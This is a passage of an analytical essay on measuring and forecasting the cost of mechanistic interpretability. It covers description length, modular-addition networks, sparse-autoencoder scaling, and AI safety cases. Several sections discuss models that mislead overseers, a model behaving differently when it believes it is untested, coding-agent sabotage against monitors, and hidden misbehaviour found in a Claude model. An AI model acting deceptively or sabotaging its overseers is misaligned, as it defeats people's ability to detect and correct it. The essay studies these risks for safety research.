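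Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's sparse transformer work, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that the field is finding simpler and more faithful circuits. In a comment on the essay, a sceptic replied that no person could hold a full explanation in mind, since AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail. The sceptic considered the weaker goal of a person being able to answer any specific question about a model, given plenty of time. Researchers who achieved this wouldn't have to choose the important questions in advance, but they would need methods that work on every part of the model, including parts nobody ever asks about.

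## Whether hours, compute and description length agree

If hours, compute and bits always ranked models in the same order, a regulator who wanted to know which of two models is harder to understand could use whichever was easiest to measure. If the rankings differ, the answer depends on the measure, even after everyone has agreed on what question an explanation must answer and how accurate it must be.

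### Short explanations that nobody can find

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in a fixed programming language. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than a million bits. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, though it would be a natural measure of how much there is to explain in a network.

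Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. Someone could then write a second program that uses it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would need perhaps a few thousand bits of code, including the first. But by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the first program can't exist.

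Running every short program to see what it prints doesn't help, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. With a limit on running time, the search would eventually finish, but it would be far too slow. The gate-by-gate description of the parity box is 232 bits long, and there are about 7 × 10⁶⁹ strings of that length. So in practice, a published description length is nearly always only an upper bound.

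Even a known short description of a model may take too much compute to use. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle determine everything about it. They would fit in a short program, but getting the weights from that program means repeating the training. The researcher suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but needing less compute to run.

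Deliberate concealment widens the gap further. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to read. Most cryptographers, according to ARC, believe that a strong kind called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart in polynomial time. Take two programs that sort lists by different methods. Once someone has obfuscated them, no feasible analysis could reveal which method is inside. (ARC's description is stronger, namely that an observer learns nothing beyond the program's inputs and outputs. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can guarantee this for every program, but the weaker version is bad enough for interpretability.)

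Whoever ran the obfuscator can share the original program and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. Anyone can then rerun the obfuscator and confirm that it produces the same code. This explanation is short and easy to check, even though nobody could have found it from the code.

This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like it. ARC takes it seriously because training selects weights whose behaviour looks good to people, and these may include weights that mislead them. Partly for this reason, ARC wants its explainer to follow training and record each structure as it forms. The ARC researcher believes that probes can't withstand an adversarial model unless the explainer tracks training in this way, but admits that this part of the agenda contains "a lot of half-baked thoughts". ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

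### How the language changes the length

Whether two boxes are equally complex can depend on the language used to describe them. Suppose a second box returns 1 only when all 20 of its input bits are 1. In a language with one gate for "exactly one of these two" and another for "both of these two", this box and the parity box each take 19 gates. In a language of if-then rules, where each rule lists bits that must be on or off for the output to be 1, the second box takes one rule. Parity takes 524,288 rules, because changing any single bit changes the answer, so every rule has to mention all 20 bits.

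Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes description length by a limited amount, because a program in one language becomes a program in another if we attach a translator of fixed length. A 10,000-bit translator hardly affects a comparison between descriptions that differ by a billion bits, but it could reverse one between descriptions of 500 and 800 bits. This limit isn't guaranteed for the language of if-then rules or for most of the codes that researchers use for networks, because they aren't general-purpose.

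ARC's surprise accounting has a similar weakness. The 23-bit figure for explaining a circuit that always outputs TRUE depends on a reference class, meaning the set of circuits that one treats as equally likely beforehand. In ARC's class, every gate is an AND or an OR, and each input to a gate may pass through a NOT first. ARC's researchers concede that this choice was somewhat arbitrary and that they haven't resolved the problem.

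The choice changes the total. A gate in ARC's class involves three yes-or-no choices, so matching a gate in the bottom half to its partner in the top half takes 3 bits. The seven pairs take 21 bits, and the final gate and its inputs take 2 more, for a total of 23. If the class instead contained all 16 possible two-input gates, each pair would take 4 bits and the total would be 30. Someone who already expected the two halves to be opposites would need hardly any bits.

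Moving part of an explanation into the tool that uses it shortens the explanation. Suppose an estimator can track correlations between 1,000 neurons. Specifying which of the roughly 500,000 pairs to track takes about 500,000 bits, one for each pair. If the estimator has a setting that tracks every pair, turning it on takes 1 bit, but the computer does at least as much work.

Likewise, a reader's prior knowledge determines the part of the description length that varies from one interpreter to another. A mathematician who knows Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, already has most of the vocabulary needed to describe one of the best-understood networks in the field.

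### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse engineered the algorithm that a one-layer transformer uses to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113.

1. Turn each number into an angle on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle's sine and cosine.
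2. Add the two angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, rotate back by the angle wc to get cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. Add up the results for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and choose the c with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right one. Different wrong answers score almost as high at different frequencies, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the right answer from the rest.

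The formula in step 3, with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

Nanda told Filan's podcast, AXRP (2023), that finding this algorithm took "a week and a half of staring at the weights" and another week or two of refinement. The algorithm now seems obvious to Nanda, but Nanda stressed that it was not obvious in advance. A researcher at DeepMind had independently found the same algorithm, and someone else might have needed more or less time.

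What seems obvious also depends on knowing the set-up. A mathematician's *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness' of the Nanda—Lieberum addition* algorithm warns casual readers that the network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, so it gets 113 unrelated symbols with nothing to indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Someone who imagines it receives ordinary quantities will wonder why it doesn't just add them.

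The table compares this network with the networks whose MLP layer Yip and colleagues explained as estimating an integral. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| | Nanda and colleagues | Yip and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Addition modulo 59 |
| Parameters | About 226,000 | About 180,000 in use |
| Stated algorithm | One cosine formula and five frequencies | One integral and, in the main network, four frequencies |
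| Checking the MLP layer | Run all 12,769 inputs | One pass over 512 neurons, for a loose bound |
| Time to find the explanation | 2.5 to 3.5 weeks | Not reported |
| Training | 40,000 passes over the data | 10,000 passes, taking 11 to 12 GPU-minutes |

For a reader who knows what a cosine is, the formula for the first network, including its frequencies and coefficients, fits in under 1,000 bits, while the weights take about 7 million at 32 bits each. This description is thousands of times shorter, but it didn't reduce the compute needed to check the MLP layer. That layer was still unexplained, so checking it meant running every input. Yip and colleagues reduced that compute almost two years later, in a slightly different kind of network.

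Measured in hours, however, understanding the model cost far more than training it. At 40 hours a week, Nanda's work took 100 to 140 hours, which would cost $12,500 to $17,500 at Shah's rate. If the training ran at the same speed per pass as it did for Yip and colleagues, it took about 46 GPU-minutes, or less than a dollar's worth of compute at a dollar per GPU-hour. Understanding the model then cost around 20,000 times as much as training it, not far from Shah's ratio of 50,000 for the image classifier. Both ratios are high largely because training cost so little. In a review of the original write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda himself calls this an "unusually easy" case for interpretability and says that some details of the model remained unclear.

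The network also provides a small test of ARC's plan to watch training. It first memorises its training examples, then suddenly starts to get unseen sums right after about 10,000 passes, a phenomenon called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training using only the five key frequencies. This improved well before the sudden jump, so the structure could be detected while the network was still failing on unseen sums. But they knew which frequencies to look for because they had already explained the finished network, whereas ARC needs a method that can detect structure nobody has described yet.

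### How much the next network costs

Filan expected that explaining one network would make the next one easier to explain. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested how well this holds for addition modulo 59. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another that gave every position equal attention. Both networks got every sum right, and both arranged the numbers on circles.

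The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network used the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. The Clock has to multiply its inputs together, while the Pizza only needs absolute values, which are easier to build from ReLU.

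The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network's confidence should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers, and it did. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

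Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks, varying the width and how much of the ordinary attention they kept. Only 34 percent of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers on circles. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 10, 12 and 6 percent. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Someone who understood both the Clock and the Pizza would still lack an explanation for about two thirds of the one-layer networks. The exact share depends on the settings they tried, but all these networks had learned the same simple task.

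Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted the outputs of their main Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98 percent of the variation rather than 86 percent. Most of the network's neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which helps it handle numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles at these doubled frequencies but thought they played no significant role in the final predictions. So the accepted explanation got longer as researchers looked more closely at the same kind of network.

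The earlier work did make it easier to sort networks, because Zhong and colleagues turned their observations into two automatic tests. One measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, which happens in a Pizza but not in a Clock. Their Pizza network scored 99 percent and their Clock 33 percent. The other measures how little the confidence in the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs, and the Pizza scored 0.17 and the Clock 0.85. A computer can run both tests on a new network without anyone studying its weights. If the network is a Clock with five frequencies, specifying which five takes only about 22 more bits. If it's neither a Clock nor a Pizza, someone has to spend hours working out how it works.

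The original explanation has also carried over to other architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network and confirms, by changing the weights, that the frequencies matter for accuracy. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for some other modular operations, because they have no known analytical algorithm to compare a network with.

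*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Fourier explanation to networks that combine rearrangements of objects, replacing rotations with matrices. A second team studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, both explanations missed part of the structure, and neither was enough to prove a useful bound on accuracy. The combined explanation was enough, but checking it was only three times faster than running the network on every input. Here too, researchers would ordinarily judge the gain in understanding to be large, but it saved little compute.

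Later work may make the whole collection easier to explain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm behind the variants. If that is right, a reader could learn one explanation instead of several. The networks trained in 2023 would still have the same weights, but explaining them would take fewer hours, and also fewer bits for anyone who knew the new algorithm. *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, a post about an even simpler network for modular addition, expresses surprise that its construction "took so long to find" after many people had spent 18 months on the problem.

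### An experiment that would settle it

To test this directly, independent teams would score the same networks in all three units. They would all answer the same question to the same accuracy, such as predicting each network's error rate from its weights to within one percentage point. The teams would log their hours, including false starts, and write their explanations in an agreed code so that someone else could count the bits. A third group would measure the compute needed to check each explanation. Several teams would have to study each network, taking the networks in different orders, because a team that has just explained one Clock network will be quicker with the next.

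Nobody appears to have tested whether hours, compute and description length agree. Gross and colleagues came closest, reporting a "suggestive correlation" between the compute needed to check a proof and the dimensions it leaves unexplained. But they compared different proofs about one kind of network, didn't count hours, and produced both numbers themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and treat a proof's computational efficiency as a measure of its simplicity. That is reasonable for formal proofs, since a proof that records every step of a computation gets longer in proportion to the computation. But the explanation behind a proof can be very short even when the proof is long.

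Training the networks would cost almost nothing, since Yip and colleagues trained 151 of them in about 30 GPU-hours. Labor would be the main expense. If three teams each spent three person-weeks on each of 30 networks, the work would take 10,800 hours, which is more than five person-years, and would cost about $1.35 million at Shah's rate.

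## How the cost grows with model size and whether it can be forecast

The same kind of experiment would also be the start of a forecast if the networks came in different sizes. To predict what it will take to explain a model that nobody has trained yet, researchers need the cost of answering one question, to one level of accuracy, for models of several sizes. They can then fit a curve, usually a power law:

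explanation cost = a × Nᵇ.

A power law for the cost has the form aN^b, where N is the number of parameters, a sets the overall level, and b determines how steeply the cost grows. Suppose a team needs 10 hours to explain a network with a million parameters and 50 hours for one with 10 million. A tenfold increase in size multiplies the time by 5, so b = log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7, and a network with 100 million parameters should take 250 hours. A power law can fit any two points, so the team would have to explain the third network to test this forecast.

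Nobody appears to have published such a series for mechanistic explanations. ARC asked the same question about networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters, but it failed on the largest and didn't report how many hours the work took.

### How fast training costs grow

The cost ratio also depends on the cost of training, which grows faster than the network does. Filan and Shah settled on a rough exponent in their 2020 exchange. An early study of language models had found that prediction loss falls as N^−0.08 when only the number of parameters limits the model, and as C^−0.05 when only the training compute C does. If both limits give the same loss, then

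C^−0.05 = N^−0.08, so C = N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6.

Neither of them showed that the two losses are equal. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues derived a different rule, known as Chinchilla, for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. The rule is to increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, N. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so it grows as N². A model 10 times as large takes about 40 times as much compute by the first estimate and 100 times as much under Chinchilla.

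Under the N² rule, explanation cost can therefore grow as fast as N² without raising the ratio. If the cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the ratio falls tenfold whenever models get 10 times larger. If somebody has to examine every pair of parts, and the number of parts grows in proportion to the parameters, the cost grows as N² and the ratio stays the same. The ratio rises only if the cost grows faster than N², as it would if somebody had to examine every group of three parts.

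How fast the work grows also depends on whether it is proportional to the number of neurons or the number of parameters. Doubling a network's width doubles its neurons but roughly quadruples the weights between them, so work proportional to the number of neurons grows only as the square root of the number of parameters. Shah preferred to count parameters because a neuron with more inputs is probably harder to explain.

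Shah's estimate implies very different costs for a larger model depending on which of these exponents holds. Shah estimated that an image classifier that cost $50 to train cost 50,000 times as much to understand. A $100 million model costs 2 million times as much to train as the classifier. At constant prices, if explanation cost grows as the square root of training cost (in proportion to the parameters, under the N² rule), understanding the larger model would cost about 35 times as much as training it. If explanation cost grows as training cost to the power 1.5, understanding the model would cost about 71 million times as much as training it.

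### A worked forecast

Suppose the cost of explaining a model grows as Cᵖ, where C is its training compute. The ratio of explanation cost to training compute then grows as Cᵖ⁻¹. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if p = 1.5, the ratio rises by a factor of 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2 each year, or 25-fold in four years. If p = 1, it doesn't change. If p = 0.8, it falls by about 28 percent a year, or about 72 percent over four years.

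The exponent p matters more here than the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for yearly growth in compute is fourfold to sixfold, which would put the 25-fold rise anywhere from 16-fold to 36-fold. Changing p from 1.5 to 1.4 or 1.6 would make it 13-fold or 48-fold. Researchers have measured the growth rate for years, but the value of 1.5 for p is only illustrative.

So far the forecast counts both costs in the same unit of work, but a forecast in dollars also depends on the price of each kind of work. Training costs rise only 3.5-fold a year, because each FLOP gets cheaper. AI work gets cheaper too, while the price of human work doesn't fall in this way. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. It falls fastest when a level of performance is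 new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The table shows the factor by which the ratio changes each year. In the first row, the work grows 5^1.5 ≈ 11.2-fold and training costs grow 3.5-fold, so at constant wages the ratio grows by a factor of 11.2/3.5 = 3.2. Dividing this factor by 13 gives the last column.

| Explanation work grows as | In units of work | In dollars, constant wages | In dollars, AI labour 4.7 times cheaper each year | In dollars, AI labour 13 times cheaper each year |
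|---|---|---|---|---|
| C^1.5 | × 2.2 | × 3.2 | × 0.68 | × 0.25 |
| C | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 0.30 | × 0.11 |
| C^0.8 | × 0.72 | × 1.0 | × 0.22 | × 0.08 |

If AI can do the work, falling prices more than offset the growth in work for every exponent in the table. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the work would have to grow faster than about C^2.4 for the ratio to rise. This is a strong argument for automation, but the 13-fold estimate comes from five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which resembles reverse-engineering a network. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of the same trend, cites falls of about 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

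A more serious problem is that the 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of ability. If explaining each new generation of models requires the newest AI, buyers can't wait for the price to drop. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of running frontier models grows 3- to 18-fold a year. A given explanation doesn't necessarily become more expensive, because newer models also do more for the money, but whether the 13-fold figure applies depends on which model the work needs.

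People may also have to keep doing part of the work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that the price of finished work includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off, and expected this price to fall much more slowly. If people must do 10 percent of the work of explaining a model, even free AI labour would cut the bill only tenfold, and in the C^1.5 case the ratio would return to its starting value after two years.

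### What the curves for sparse autoencoders show

Researchers have measured costs at different model sizes most carefully for sparse autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained them on GPT-2 small and on a series of models ending with GPT-4. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

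This comparison is the closest existing thing to a proper forecast because it holds both the question and the accuracy fixed. But the question is only how many features it takes to rebuild the activations at one layer. OpenAI also hasn't published GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't easily turn the trend into an exponent.

The compute needed to train one dictionary is easier to work out. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, notes that it grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed to finish training a dictionary for GPT-4 grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Compute therefore grows as about n^1.65, so doubling the dictionary takes about 3.1 times as much. They expect the token trend to stop holding for very large dictionaries, because each feature would eventually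 get almost no training signal. If tokens had to grow in proportion to n, doubling the dictionary would take four times as much compute.

Their fitted formula for GPT-4 also relates error to dictionary size. With 32 active features, it works out as

error ≈ 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20,

where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. For 16 million features, their largest dictionary, the formula gives an error of 0.30. A larger dictionary could remove only a third of that. Halving this removable third would take about 71 times as many features, or 1.1 billion, and roughly 1,100 times as much compute. An error of 0.10 is out of reach at any size, because the second term doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows.

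A modest change in the required accuracy can thus change the forecast for this method from resource-intensive to impossible. Allowing more active features lowers the floor only slightly, to about 0.18 with 128 active features. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that the formula comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network, so the exponent and the floor might differ at other layers.

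How researchers score accuracy also matters. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary scores only 10 percent on the training-compute measure that Bushnaq and colleagues used. It scores 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares the damage the dictionary causes with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero. The dictionary would therefore meet a 95 percent accuracy target on the older measure but fall far short of it on the training-compute measure.

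Better methods can also reduce the compute needed at every scale. Many features in a large dictionary stop activating during training, and the compute spent on these "dead" features is wasted. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. In their own tests, up to 90 percent of features died without precautions. When they used different initial weights and added a training term that revives dead features, only 7 percent of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary were dead.

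### Covering a whole model

Most of these figures concern one layer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect that training dictionaries for a whole model would take a relatively large amount of compute compared with training the model, because a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. They consider it unclear whether this relative amount of compute grows faster or more slowly than the model, because nobody has publicly tried to cover every set of activations. They cite partial efforts such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for many layers of the Gemma 2 models.

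In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 128,000 features on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The largest dictionary has about a billion parameters. Dictionaries of that size for all 32 layers of the model would have about 34 billion parameters in total, more than four times as many as the model. But Koriagin and colleagues trained each dictionary on at most 1.28 billion tokens, while Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion. At the usual six FLOPs per parameter per token, training the full set would take roughly 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 0.04 percent of the compute used to train the model.

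By this estimate, training one dictionary per layer takes little compute, despite the number of parameters. But the largest dictionary that Koriagin and colleagues tested left 28 percent of the variation in its layer unexplained. If the exponents for GPT-4 applied to Llama, halving the removable part of the error would raise the compute from 0.04 percent to about 40 percent of that used to train the model. These figures don't include labelling the features or working out how they combine.

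Storing the recorded activations can be a bigger obstacle than compute. At 16 bits per number, 1.28 billion tokens of activations from one layer of Llama take about 10.5 terabytes, and all 32 layers take 336 terabytes. Koriagin and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations works almost as well. One sixty-fourth of the activations was enough for the smallest dictionary and an eighth for the largest, which would cut the 336 terabytes to 42. The number of activations needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and hardly grew with the length of training once training was long enough. Repetition doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the dictionaries, because the number of training steps stays the same.

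Koriagin and colleagues also trained dictionaries of the same size, 32,000 features, on three Qwen3 models. The dictionaries explained 79.6 percent of the variation in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. This fits the trend Gao and colleagues found, and the sizes of the Qwen3 models are public.

The 5.3-point gap between the Qwen models can be used to estimate how compute grows with model size, but only with numbers from elsewhere. In the Llama experiments, doubling the dictionary from 32,000 features added 2.2 percentage points, and doubling it again added 1.7. At that rate, closing the gap would take three or four doublings, so a model 4.7 times as large would need a dictionary 8 to 16 times as large. With compute growing as n^1.65, where n is the number of features, the compute for one layer's dictionary would then grow as N to a power between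 2.2 and 3.0, where N is the model's size.

Training compute grows as N² under the Chinchilla rule, so the ratio would rise. This suggests that explanation could need more compute relative to training as models grow, even for this narrow question. But two models and a slope taken from a third are far too little data for a forecast. If the ratio grew 2.2-fold a year, it would take almost ten years to rise from 0.04 percent to 100 percent.

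### Whether each part gets harder to read

A larger model could be harder to explain because it has more parts, because each part is harder to understand, or both. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the second possibility on nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Larger models might instead have been easier to understand, because a model with more units has less need for superposition and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

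For each task, the researchers picked a unit of a model, such as a channel that responds to some visual pattern, and showed a participant nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then had to say which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers chose about 84 units at random from each model and collected more than 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people.

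With ordinary photographs as the examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million didn't help either. With synthetic images designed to activate the unit, scores tended to be lower for models that classified images more accurately.

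The question was the same for every model, which is rare in this field. The study measured how well people did with a fixed amount of help rather than the effort needed to reach a fixed score, but the result still bears on cost. If a unit is about as hard to read in a large model as in a small one, reading all the units takes work proportional to their number, and the cost ratio should fall as models grow. However, the 80 percent was for the easiest version of the task, which used the most and least activating images available, and scores dropped sharply when the researchers made it harder. Knowing what every unit responds to also falls well short of knowing how the model works, and the largest model was tiny compared with today's language models.

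*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing another kind of explanation, saliency maps, with the true position of the object. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Madsen and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models with built-in concepts, where interpretability metrics improved with compute, but those models contain a module designed to make them interpretable.

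*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, gives three reasons why language models above 70 billion parameters may be harder to analyse: components in different layers can combine in more ways, superposition may be more severe, and each output may depend on many attention heads at once. These reasons are plausible, but the survey doesn't measure the effects, and the first doesn't by itself imply a higher cost ratio. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, while Llama-3.1 70B has about 565 times as many parameters and 5,120 heads. The larger model therefore has about 1,300 times as many pairs of heads and 45,000 times as many groups of three, but under the N² rule its training compute is about 320,000 times as large. The ratio would rise only if each combination also became much harder to analyse, as the other two reasons suggest.

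### Predictions with dates

Epoch AI expects recent trends in training compute and spending to continue through 2030. Four more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute for a frontier model by 625. However, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs can keep up that pace only by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the ratio in the C^1.5 forecast would rise about 6-fold in four years instead of 25-fold.

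In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He worried that that might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

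There is no public sign that Anthropic has met the goal, and the end of 2027 is about thirteen months away. It would be hard to tell if it had, because Amodei didn't define which problems count, what share of them "most" means, or how often a reliable method may miss one. The best evidence of progress is the hidden misbehaviour that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that was only one kind of problem, and they already suspected that something was wrong.

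Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet contains a billion, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of them, or about 1 percent if only the 12 million live features count. If compute grows as n^1.65, where n is the number of features, a dictionary of a billion would take about 270 times as much compute as one of 30 million. At a constant budget, with chips giving 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, Anthropic could afford that after about 14 years. If it increased its compute for dictionaries fivefold a year from 2024, it could train the larger dictionary after about three and a half years, near the end of 2027. By then Anthropic would have much larger models to explain, and it would still have to find out what the billion features do.

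A tool that detects most problems may need only a small part of that inventory, so slow progress on the inventory doesn't refute either of Amodei's dates. His bet on 2030 to 2035 has more time left, and the evidence since he made it is mixed. AI labour has become much cheaper, which helps with any method that consists of many small analyses. But since his essay, the DeepMind team has retreated from explaining whole networks, and ARC has failed to explain a tiny one.

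## Whether a cost figure can support a safety case

Developers release models long before anyone has explained them completely, so they have to argue for a model's safety on partial evidence. In other industries, engineers make this kind of argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice began formally in the UK, and people now write safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start a safety case early in development and update it until they retire the system.

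A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim might be that a coding agent won't sabotage its owner's software. The argument might be that a monitor reviews every change and would catch an attempt. The evidence might be that the monitor caught 98 of 100 test attacks by the developer's staff. A critic can accept this evidence and still reject the argument, perhaps because the test attacks were easier to spot than real ones would be.

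In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort safety arguments into four categories. One is that a system can't cause a catastrophe, and another is that control measures would prevent one. Interpretability would help most with the argument that the system could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't try to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of several types of evidence.

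### Interpretability in safety cases so far

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), an early proposal on Anthropic's blog, describes how a developer might justify releasing a model at "ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might be capable of catastrophic harm. In one sketch, which relies on interpretability, the developer would use sparse autoencoders to find features associated with deception or harmful plans, then monitor those features while the model is in use. Researchers would also manipulate features to test whether the model behaves differently when it does not classify its situation as a test. To validate the method, one team would build deliberately misaligned models and another would try to detect them.

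The sketch has a strict rule that the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one if the worrying features activate more than a handful of times in use. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find such features, since automated labelling needs examples of a feature activating and these by definition almost never activate on harmless text. The argument also fails if a model can sabotage something without activating any of the features researchers have identified. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* acknowledges that reliable features are hard to find and that they may not separate harmful contexts from harmless ones. It concludes that none of its sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

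The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also began working with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, on sketches of safety cases that use interpretability-based evaluations.

Anthropic has since written safety cases for models it uses. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took six months and used information from hundreds of people. A safety case therefore takes a lot of work even when it doesn't include a full explanation of the model.

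The successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". None of the eight main claims in the report's misalignment section is that anyone understands how the models work. One claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Interpretability could contribute to that assessment, as it did when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, but it would be one piece of evidence among many.

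In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

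Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though they say Anthropic made no redactions and they changed no conclusions. Even so, the review is good evidence that the safety argument currently relies little on interpretability. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the argument doesn't require knowing its objectives. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and another will have to replace it.

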